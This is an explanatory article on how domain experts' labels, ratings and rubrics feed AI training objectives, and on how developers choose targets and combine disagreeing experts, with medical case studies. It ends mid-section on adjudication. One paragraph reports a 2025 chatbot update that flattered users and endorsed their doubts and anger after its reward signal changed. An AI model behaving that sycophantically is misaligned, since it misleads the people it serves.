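# Domain experts as annotators and raters in AI training, and who controls the objective

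## What specialists are asked to do, and which decisions others make

Companies that build AI systems pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to judge what the systems produce and to write examples of what they should produce. A specialist, or domain expert, has recognised training or practice in the field where the model will work. The developer, which is the company or research team that builds and trains the model, turns the specialist's judgments into numbers. Training then adjusts the model to raise or lower a quantity called the objective, such as agreement with a set of labels or a score for the quality of an answer.

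An expert's judgment can be one of many steps before a model is released. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies in serious mental-health situations, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). One of these psychiatrists might read a reply to a user who thinks that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and mark the reply undesirable. By then, OpenAI's staff had mapped the kinds of harm they wanted to reduce and written guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, which the company calls taxonomies. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions that the company wrote. After the rating, staff pool it with others, retrain the model with the help of the guides, and run an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations to measure how well the model follows the guides. The company then decides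 whether to release the model.

A specialist can supply every judgment that goes into a training run without choosing what the run optimises. Whether that matters depends on the stage at which those judgments are used and what other people then do with them.

### Five kinds of work and where each one goes

The simplest kind of work is labelling. A radiologist marks whether a scan shows a tumour, and the label becomes the answer the model should give. In supervised learning, the developer feeds the model an input, compares its output with the stored answer, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. After many examples, the model gives similar answers on new inputs. The stored answer is the reference standard, which people often call ground truth even when it is one doctor's opinion.

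Specialists also write whole answers, called demonstrations. A clinician might, for example, write an ideal reply to a distressed user. In supervised learning, a demonstration is used much like a label, except that the model learns to make each successive word more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts in the first stage of building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their writers were contractors screened mostly for general-purpose tasks, but the method is the same when the writer is a physician.

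Demonstrations take time to write and cover only the cases that somebody thought of. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, and a scoring procedure rates each one. The developer then updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, so what the model learns depends on where the scores come from.

It can come from comparisons. Ouyang's raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single number. They fitted it so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a rater would prefer:

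P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds. If A scores one point higher, the formula puts the chance that the rater prefers A at about 73 per cent. Once the reward model was trained, the raters had no direct part in the rest of the training. The reward model scored new answers to about 31,000 prompts that nobody had labelled. From that score the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model trained on demonstrations, and in their main version they added a term for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Two coefficients set how much the penalty and the added term count, and no rater's preference determines either coefficient.

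A score can also come from a rubric, a list of written criteria, usually with points. OpenAI had more than 90 physicians help build rubrics for long, complicated conversations. A grader model, a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion, can then apply the rubric to as many answers as the developer wants. *RAR^2* (2026) uses a common scoring rule, which adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total positive points in the rubric. For example, a hypothetical rubric might give 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for asking about symptoms, and minus 4 for naming a wrong dose. An answer that urges emergency care and names a wrong dose scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125. If the penalty were minus 1, the same answer would score 0.5, even with the same verdicts from the same grader.

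The last kind of work is reviewing a finished system. Specialists try it, count its failures and report what worries them. Their findings inform the decision to release, withhold or repair the system, but don't necessarily affect its training. In practice, the kinds of work overlap. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes physicians who review example replies and also supply the material for rubrics and evaluation criteria.

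Developers do not call on all these skills equally. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine-learning publications and recorded what the experts in them did. Experts took part in data collection in 44 cases and in problem formulation in 4. Problem formulation means deciding what the algorithm should predict and how people should use it. Experts provided data for training or testing in 37 cases and acted as designers in 4. The sample is biased to an unknown degree because the search caught only papers with phrases such as "domain expert" in the title, and many of the systems are very different from today's chatbots. Still, experts rarely helped define the problem, even in papers that highlighted expertise in their titles.

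### The chain of decisions

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosopher's study of how developers use human feedback, lists the choices that designers must make before a rating has any effect: which annotators to hire, what to tell them, how to check their work, and how to combine their answers. The table adds earlier and later choices. Its last column describes the usual arrangement in published work, though there are exceptions.

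| Decision | What it settles | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Which measurable thing stands in for what people care about | The developer; specialists may comment on a draft |
| Choice of people | Which qualifications count, and how many raters see each item | The developer, sometimes through a staffing firm |
| Instructions | What raters look for, and which value wins in a conflict | The developer |
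| Combination of judgments | Vote, average, discussion or a senior colleague's verdict | The developer |
| Weights | How much each criterion and each source of reward counts | The developer; specialists sometimes set points within a rubric |
| Grader | Which model applies the criteria, and with what prompt | The developer |
| Release | Whether the system reaches users | The developer's management |

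Researchers can use instructions to set raters' priorities as well as to clarify the task. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could therefore rank the same two answers differently in the final evaluation than during training.

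The weight given to each criterion is also a design choice. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a method for training models on medical questions, weights every criterion equally, while other teams in the same field assign different positive and negative values. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice and weighting of reward signals shape how a model behaves. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. By its own assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, and the updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. Some testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because test results and user data were good, and began withdrawing it three days later. Those testers were in-house model designers, so the episode is not evidence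 of how OpenAI treats outside doctors, but it does show that the company, rather than its testers, made the release decision.

It would be easy to conclude that whoever sets the weights controls everything. One experiment suggests otherwise. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, all of them at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Subject-matter experts graded roughly 100 rewrites on a scale from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria, with weights that came from the experts, and had an unchanging grader model apply them throughout training. The reward for each rewrite was then

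R = a × (retrieval score) + (1 − a) × (expert rubric score)

where the retrieval score measured automatically whether the search found the right passages. The team chose a, and tried giving the expert score 15, 30 and 45 per cent of the reward. The right document appeared among the top three results between 73.6 and 74.0 per cent of the time at all three settings, against 71.9 per cent when the team left the expert criteria out. Having the experts' criteria in the reward mattered; their exact share, within that range, hardly did. The test used a public set of general questions, though, and the two parts of the reward mostly pulled the same way. Where specialists and the developer want different things, the split could matter a good deal more.

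Specialists sometimes help decide how a model is evaluated. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnographic study of a team building a chatbot. Experts in teaching supplied example conversations and developed the evaluation criteria with the developers. The final evaluation combined expert input, the developers' judgment, and scores from a grader model.

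Coyne distinguishes three roles for a rater's judgment. As extension, it applies the developer's own view to cases the developer has no time for, and the developer may overrule it freely. As evidence, it informs the developer about the world or about what a community believes, and ignoring it without a reason would be irrational. As authority, it binds the developer to some degree even when the developer disagrees. A cardiologist's opinion looks like evidence, since developers hire cardiologists to learn what they do not know themselves. But the developer weighs that opinion against other evidence and may decide against it. A medical licence does not give a rater authority in Coyne's sense, which comes from representing the public and from the developer's consent to be bound. OpenAI's statement that mental-health professionals "helped inform decisions" about when ChatGPT should summarise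 earlier context for safety purposes fits the role of evidence.

### Measuring whether raters agree

Before a developer can combine raters' judgments, it needs to know how much they differ. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It makes raters look more consistent than they are when one verdict is common, because two people who both say "acceptable" most of the time will often agree by chance.

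Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o stands for the share of items on which the raters actually agreed, and p_e for the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their usual proportion of verdicts but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

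Suppose two raters judge 100 chatbot replies. They agree on 80, and each calls 80 of the 100 acceptable. By chance, both would say "acceptable" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time and "unacceptable" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It is much lower than the raw agreement because the raters agree less about which replies to reject. They both accepted 70 replies, both rejected 10, and split on the other 20. Each rejected 20 in all, so when one rejected a reply, the other did too only half the time. If the rejected replies are the dangerous ones, that 50 per cent agreement matters more than the overall 80 per cent.

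The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's mental-health ratings, where clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This is raw agreement, and kappa cannot be calculated from it without knowing how often each clinician called a reply desirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each had called half the replies desirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if each had called 80 per cent desirable.

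Vanbelle and colleagues point out that when nearly all the items are alike, kappa can fall close to zero even though raters agree on 85 per cent of them. A low value may therefore reflect the choice of items as well as the raters. Kappa is also imprecise when samples are small. In their teaching example, five obstetricians each classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal, and average kappa across the pairs is 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67. Much of the disagreement comes from one obstetrician, who called 12 traces abnormal where the others called between 6 and 9. Without that rater, kappa rises to 0.75.

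For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for empathy, researchers generally use the intraclass correlation to measure agreement. It is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, a study of three psychiatrists, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) follow a common convention that treats values below 0.40 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as excellent.

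The meaning of such a figure depends on whether it counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, and whether it describes one rater or the average of several. If one rater gives four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a colleague gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the version that measures consistency is a perfect 1, while the version that measures absolute agreement is about 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that such a gap points to systematic bias between raters. Averaging cancels some error, so a single-rater value of 0.40 becomes about 0.67 for the mean of three raters, even though the three agree with each other no better than before.

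Any of these measures can be high even when the question was badly chosen. Two doctors reviewing 100 patient records could agree every time on whether the hospital stay lasted more than a week, giving a kappa of 1. Their agreement wouldn't show that length of stay is a sensible proxy for how ill the patients were, and the person who chose that proxy may not have been a doctor.

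## Choosing what the label stands for

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are scarce, so hospitals use algorithms to decide whom to consider. Ideally, an algorithm would find the people who would benefit most. But no medical record contains that benefit, because it is the difference between how a patient would fare with the programme and without it, and each patient experiences only one of the two.

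The developer therefore substitutes need for benefit, assuming that the people with the greatest need will benefit most. Need isn't in the records either, so the developer picks something that is, such as the cost of a patient's care the following year. Cost is then the proxy target, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. The developer trains a model to predict each patient's costs in one year from their records of the year before. The training doesn't penalise the model for missing a very sick patient whose care turns out to cost little.

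Suppose a programme has two places and four candidates, and a model can predict next year perfectly.

| Patient | Chronic conditions next year | Cost of care next year | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $9,000 | 0.781 |
| B | 3 | $16,000 | 0.800 |
| C | 4 | $12,000 | 0.775 |
| D | 2 | $4,000 | 0.325 |

The combined score is the average of the two figures after each is divided by the highest in its column. Ranking by cost gives the places to B and C, ranking by illness gives them to A and C, and ranking by the combined score gives them to A and B. C therefore gets no place under the combined score, despite coming second on both lists. The predictions are perfect in all three cases. A's care might be cheap because A is coping well or because A can't take time off work to see a doctor, and the cost figure is the same either way.

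No doctor labelled anything in this example. The costs come from bills, and the developer could settle the most important question about the objective before hiring any specialists. A label's name can also hide what the label stands for. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes a hiring model whose training data marks each person as a "good candidate" or not. Somebody has to decide whether "good" means a company hired the person or a supervisor later praised them.

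### An algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a proxy target. The researchers obtained a real care-management algorithm's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical and insurance records. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk qualified for the care-management programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients above the 55th percentile.

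The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, the two should have been equally ill on average. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

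When Obermeyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with cost in place of illness, the gap almost vanished. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The algorithm predicted cost, its assigned target, about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year, with less spent on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers suggested other causes, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of cost would understate how ill Black patients were.

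To gauge the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the second figure measures the gap rather than forecasting what a better algorithm would achieve.

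For a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, all without race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest, in data kept out of training.

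| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. But the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first row to the last, so a developer who looked only at the performance columns might wrongly think the choice of label hardly mattered. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions also finds more of the illness but less of the spending, and an insurer may weigh that trade-off differently from a patient.

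There were reasons to choose cost. The programme existed partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A developer that switched to predicting illness could expect a worse result in that comparison. Counting chronic conditions also has a flaw, because a condition enters the record only after a clinician has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor still look healthier than they are.

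Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they were choosing from a list ranked by someone else's target, and they barely corrected for its flaws. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 per cent Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent. The doctors were not wholly responsible for the result, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended.

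The algorithm's developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers said this began an unpaid collaboration to put the improvement into a later version. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about AI failures, Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading".

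New York's heads of financial services and health wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, telling it to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it (Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). Another vendor, Milliman (2020), used the study's definition of bias to test two of its own diagnosis-based models and found no sign of bias. This is somewhat reassuring, though Milliman has an interest in finding its own products unbiased.

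*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels before anyone builds a full model. On data from the cost study, it needed only 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available, to identify the least biased of the same three labels, though people must still propose the candidates. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to examine which inputs a model should have when its label is a proxy. More information usually improves a forecast, but with a poor label it can make the model better at predicting the wrong thing. For instance, if people who live far from a clinic spend less on care, adding distance to a cost model will lower their scores however ill they are.

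### Four places to find a medical target

Bills are convenient, but a developer who wants a label closer to health can look elsewhere.

| Source of the target | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's opinion | Trained judgment on almost any case | Repeats whatever the profession overlooks |
| Later outcome | An answer that does not rest on someone's reading of the case | Slow, often missing, and partly a result of the care given |
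| Patient's report | What the patient feels | People use the same scale differently, and a symptom can have many causes |
| Clinicians' notes | A judgment of the whole illness, already written | Doctors write them for other purposes, and someone must turn them into numbers |

Specialist opinion is often the easiest label to obtain. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes what happened when a hospital relied on it. The researchers spent 11 months with the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers, most of them practising radiologists, considered five AI tools. The developers had reported impressive accuracy, usually as an AUC (area under the curve). For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is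 perfect. A tool for judging a child's bone age from a hand X-ray scored 0.989. A mammogram tool scored 0.93, 0.11 better than radiologists.

An AUC measures how well a tool matches its labels, so the managers checked who had supplied the labels. Three paediatric radiologists had labelled the bone-age images, and four radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience had labelled chest X-rays for another tool. Satisfied, the managers tried all five tools on their own patients, with labels mostly from their own specialists, and were disappointed with every one. One manager complained that the brain-tumour tool's outline included "half the scalp".

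To find an explanation, the managers compared the labels with their own daily work. Radiologists normally read a mammogram beside the patient's earlier ones, and skipping that step counts as malpractice. The readers in the mammogram tool's study had worked without earlier images because its developers wanted a like-for-like comparison between human and machine. Lebovitz and colleagues treat this as a defect in the labels. But they also list biopsy results as that tool's reference standard, so the missing images may mainly have made the human radiologists look worse. The ultrasound tool raised a similar worry because it used two cropped images and ignored clinical details that the department's doctors thought essential. Combining several readers' labels can reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but it can't make up for a step that every reader skipped.

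For bone age and brain tumours, the managers found no firm standard. Several accepted methods gave different answers, and one manager admitted they had no idea how good the department's own experts were.

The hospital's decisions suggest that expert opinion can be an adequate target, depending on a tool's use and the alternatives. The hospital went forward with three tools that had learned from opinion alone, but hesitated over two breast-cancer tools whose developers had used biopsies or a year's follow-up. Its pilots had compared the breast-cancer tools mostly with a single radiologist's opinion, so some of the apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. The managers kept the bone-age and brain-tumour tools because existing methods were so unreliable, and the chest tool because it only changed the order in which doctors read X-rays. A label too weak to support a diagnosis can be good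 enough to set that order. The managers also redefined the chest tool's target by moving enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed whose X-rays doctors read first. They could do this because they were managers as well as radiologists.

A patient's own report can reveal what specialists miss. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than others, and the grade explains little of the difference, so many researchers had suspected causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021, a team that included two of the cost study's researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays, using each patient's reported pain as the label instead of the grade. They tested it on 1,295 people whose X-rays were not in the training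 data.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among knees with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9 per cent of it. Comparing knees with the same network score cut the gap to 6.1 points, or by 43 per cent. The network's only input was the image, so whatever it added was visible there. Its scores also predicted pain within racial groups, so they weren't just a proxy for race. The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. When the team left all Black patients out of training, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size.

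Severity on an X-ray influences who is offered surgery. In the team's simulation, using the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for replacement from 11 to 22 per cent. But pain is a noisy target, and the network explained only 16 per cent of the variation in it, compared with 10 per cent for the grade. The team couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using. They also didn't test whether patients chosen this way would do better after surgery, or whether the result would hold in other groups of patients.

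Outcomes avoid some of these problems, since a biopsy result does not depend on how somebody read a scan or filled in a questionnaire. But outcomes take time, and one manager in the hospital study pointed out that a missed breast cancer may take at least a year to become apparent. Outcomes are also missing for many people, because doctors order biopsies when something looks suspicious. A collection of biopsies will therefore contain few of the cancers that looked harmless.

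A more serious problem is that outcomes depend on the care patients received. Suppose 100 patients have a warning sign, and 30 of them would die without treatment. Their doctors recognise the sign and treat all 100 at once, and 5 die. Among another 100 patients without the sign, 8 die. A model trained on deaths will learn to associate the sign with lower risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment would then withhold the care that had kept those patients alive. The same caution applies to CLR-voyance, a training method whose rubrics draw on later events in the patient's record.

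### Turning discharge notes into a reward

Survival is also a coarse measure, since a patient who walks home and one who will need dialysis for life both count as survivors. Doctors usually make the difference clear in the discharge summary, their account of the hospital stay. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses these summaries to build a reward for a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Every four hours, the system chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

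A language model read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5. The researchers' instructions defined the scores:

- 1: a sudden death that might have been avoidable
- 2: death after a long or expected decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting damage, or a move to end-of-life care
- 4: partial recovery
- 5: good recovery

The language model also gave each summary a relevance figure between 0 and 1, according to how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis. The researchers then paired stays with different scores and trained a reward model to give the better stay a higher total. The principle is the one that Ouyang and colleagues used for ranked chatbot answers, except that the total adds up the rewards for every four-hour step. Some pairs count for more than others:

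weight = (difference between the two scores) × (relevance of one stay) × (relevance of the other)

A pair of stays scored 5 and 3, with relevance of 0.9 and 0.8, has a weight of 1.44. A pair scored 4 and 3, each with relevance of 0.5, has a weight of 0.25, so the first pair counts nearly six times as much.

Tan and colleagues used the reward from the notes to train a treatment policy on past records of intensive-care patients in Boston. They trained other policies in the same way with rewards based on survival alone or on survival combined with measures such as organ failure or vital signs. The reward from the notes correlated more strongly with days free of organ support than the survival reward did (0.48 against 0.38), and slightly less strongly with death (0.57 against 0.64, in absolute value). Patients whose doctors had treated them much as the new policy would have spent more days off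 organ support and received less fluid and fewer vasopressors. Agreement between the doctors' treatment and the policy was linked to survival about as strongly as it was for the policies trained on other rewards. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

The new target clearly changed what the policy favoured, but it's much less clear that patients would do better under it, because no patient has been treated on its advice. When patients deteriorate, their doctors give them more fluid and drugs, which can take their treatment further from a policy that tends towards restraint. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for everything that happened afterwards. Some of the good fit is also circular, because the language model was instructed to consider where patients went after discharge, and the researchers then used discharge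 destination as a measure of success. The score also covers the whole hospital stay, while the system has data from at most 72 hours of it, so an unrelated infection in the third week could lower the score for a decision made on the first day.

The doctors who wrote the summaries supplied the raw judgments for this reward, though nobody asked them to rate a patient. Three other clinicians checked the language model by scoring 150 summaries themselves. It agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, with weighted kappas of 0.910 and 0.917, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones. This is good evidence that the language model applies the scale as doctors would, but little evidence that the scale is right, because the clinicians worked from the same definitions. Those definitions rank a sudden death below an expected one, and they generally put a patient who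 moves to comfort care on the same level as one who will never again breathe without a ventilator. Some patients who choose comfort care would disagree. The team reports that Tan designed the algorithm and that the clinicians' role was to validate the language model's output.

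## Combining the labels of specialists who disagree about a fact

A developer needs one answer for each case, but specialists often disagree. When a team at Google Health asked clinicians to grade the risk of glaucoma from photographs of the retina, one photograph received all four grades on a four-point scale. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 people who worked on medical imaging there, and every team described this problem. When specialists disagree about a fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, at least some of them must be wrong, and the developer needs a rule for combining their answers into one.

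### Votes and averages

A majority vote takes one verdict from each rater and returns the most common. It works well when the raters are about equally good and make different mistakes, because the others outvote a rater's occasional mistake, but it works badly when a good rater is outnumbered.

Suppose three doctors read every scan at a clinic where 30 per cent of patients have a disease (a prevalence of 0.3). A doctor's sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the doctor calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy patients the doctor calls healthy. Doctor A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Doctors B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.7. On one scan, A reports disease while B and C report none, so the majority vote is "no disease".

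If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated, majority voting will correctly label 79 per cent of the diseased patients and 87 per cent of the healthy ones. Doctor A alone would correctly label 90 per cent of each group, so the two extra opinions the clinic paid for made its labels worse.

Averaging numerical ratings preserves some of the disagreement. In the example, it gives one third instead of a flat "no". But B and C still count for as much as A, and a rater who is always harsh lowers every average. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, corrected for harshness when they averaged ratings of image quality. They subtracted each rater's mean from that rater's scores and divided the result by the spread of those scores. Such a correction doesn't help when half a panel answers 1 and the other half 5, because the average is 3 even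 though nobody gave that rating.

The median, or middle rating, is less sensitive to one extreme opinion, though it needs a rule for ties. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge the urgency of a medical case, had five emergency physicians rate each case on a four-level scale and took the median. Sometimes only four usable ratings remained and the middle two differed. If those two were neighbouring levels, the label became the boundary between them. If they were 1 and 3, the label became 3. The rule affects few cases, but it resolves every split between 1 and 3 in the same direction.

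### Estimating each doctor's errors

If the developer knows how often each doctor errs, it can weigh their verdicts properly. In the example, the chance of seeing A's "disease" and the two "no disease" verdicts is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the patient is diseased, and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if the patient is healthy. Taking prevalence into account gives

P(disease) = (0.3 × 0.144) / (0.3 × 0.144 + 0.7 × 0.049) = 0.56

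So the patient is slightly more likely to have the disease than not, despite the vote. The probability also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. With a prevalence of 0.2, the same three verdicts would give a probability of 0.42.

Usually nobody knows the doctors' error rates, because measuring them seems to require the true answers that the developer is trying to find. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the error rates and the true answers together. Their data came from anaesthetists who read a standard form completed for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

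*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the model, which assumes that each patient belongs to a true category that nobody observes. The model has a prevalence for each category and an error table for each doctor, which gives the probability of each rating for each true category. With two categories, the table contains the doctor's sensitivity, specificity and their complements, while with four it can also show that a doctor tends to rate patients in category 2 as 3s but rarely makes the opposite mistake.

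The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as each category's share of the votes, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current prevalences and error tables as correct, and calculate the probability of each category for each patient, as in the example above.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and recalculate the prevalences and error tables from them.

In the second step, the scan in the example counts as 0.56 of a diseased patient and 0.44 of a healthy one, so B's record gains 0.56 of a missed case and 0.44 of a correct all-clear. B's new sensitivity is the sum of the disease probabilities for the scans B called diseased, divided by the sum for all the scans B read. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing.

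A full error table can reveal problems that don't show up in a single accuracy score. One labeller at Google Health worked unusually fast and marked almost every image as healthy. Disease was rare in the images, so the labeller's accuracy was not dramatically lower than anyone else's, but their sensitivity was close to zero. The team noticed because it had mixed in images with known answers. Dawid and Skene's method could in principle find the same pattern without known answers, and would then give that labeller's "healthy" labels almost no weight.

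In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did. The gap grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when the simulated annotators were more prone to misses than to false alarms. Giving each annotator a single reliability weight barely improved on the vote. The labels were for shop products, however, and each simulated annotator made mistakes independently of the others, which is what the method assumes.

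The method assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one doctor's mistake makes another's no more likely. This doesn't always hold, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see, and doctors who trained together may share habits. Suppose C repeats whatever B says. C's verdict then adds no information, and the correct probability of disease in the example is 0.69, but a calculation that treats B and C as independent still gives 0.56. If every doctor misses the same faint tumour, the method will treat their agreement as strong evidence that the patient is healthy.

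Small samples are another problem, because a doctor who happens to catch every case can end up with an estimated sensitivity of exactly 1. A single "no disease" from that doctor then rules out disease, whatever the others think. Pullin and colleagues guard against this by crediting each doctor in advance with roughly eight imaginary ratings per category, 60 per cent of them correct. Items with known answers are better still, if there are any. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items to anchor the estimates when combining two language models' verdicts about software.

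Dawid and Skene's method did poorly in a test on real X-rays with only two human readers. Fytas and colleagues had two consultant radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The researchers then checked which automatic rule came closest to the senior radiologist's final labels. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Dawid and Skene's method reached a kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.21 for calling an X-ray positive only when both readers did and about 0.90 for calling it positive when either did.

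When two readers differ, there is no third opinion to help show which of them is more reliable, so the weak result is not surprising. The either-reader rule succeeded because the senior radiologist nearly always sided with whoever had reported the collapse. The readers may have missed real cases, or the senior radiologist may have been quick to diagnose a collapse, and we can't tell which from the labels. The researchers then relied mainly on the either-reader rule for 735 X-rays from a public American collection that no senior radiologist had reviewed, so one person's judgments in Cambridge influenced the labels of patients on another continent.

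### Settling disagreements by discussion

Adjudication lets specialists look at a case again and sometimes hear each other's reasons. Unlike a vote, which only counts existing opinions, it allows an adjudicator to point out a lesion that two colleagues overlooked. It takes far more of the specialists' time, because they must return to the case and often have to arrange a meeting.

The best-known comparison concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a neural network to detect it in photographs of the eye. Ophthalmologists and final-year residents each graded images alone, without discussing disagreements, and the majority decision became the reference standard.

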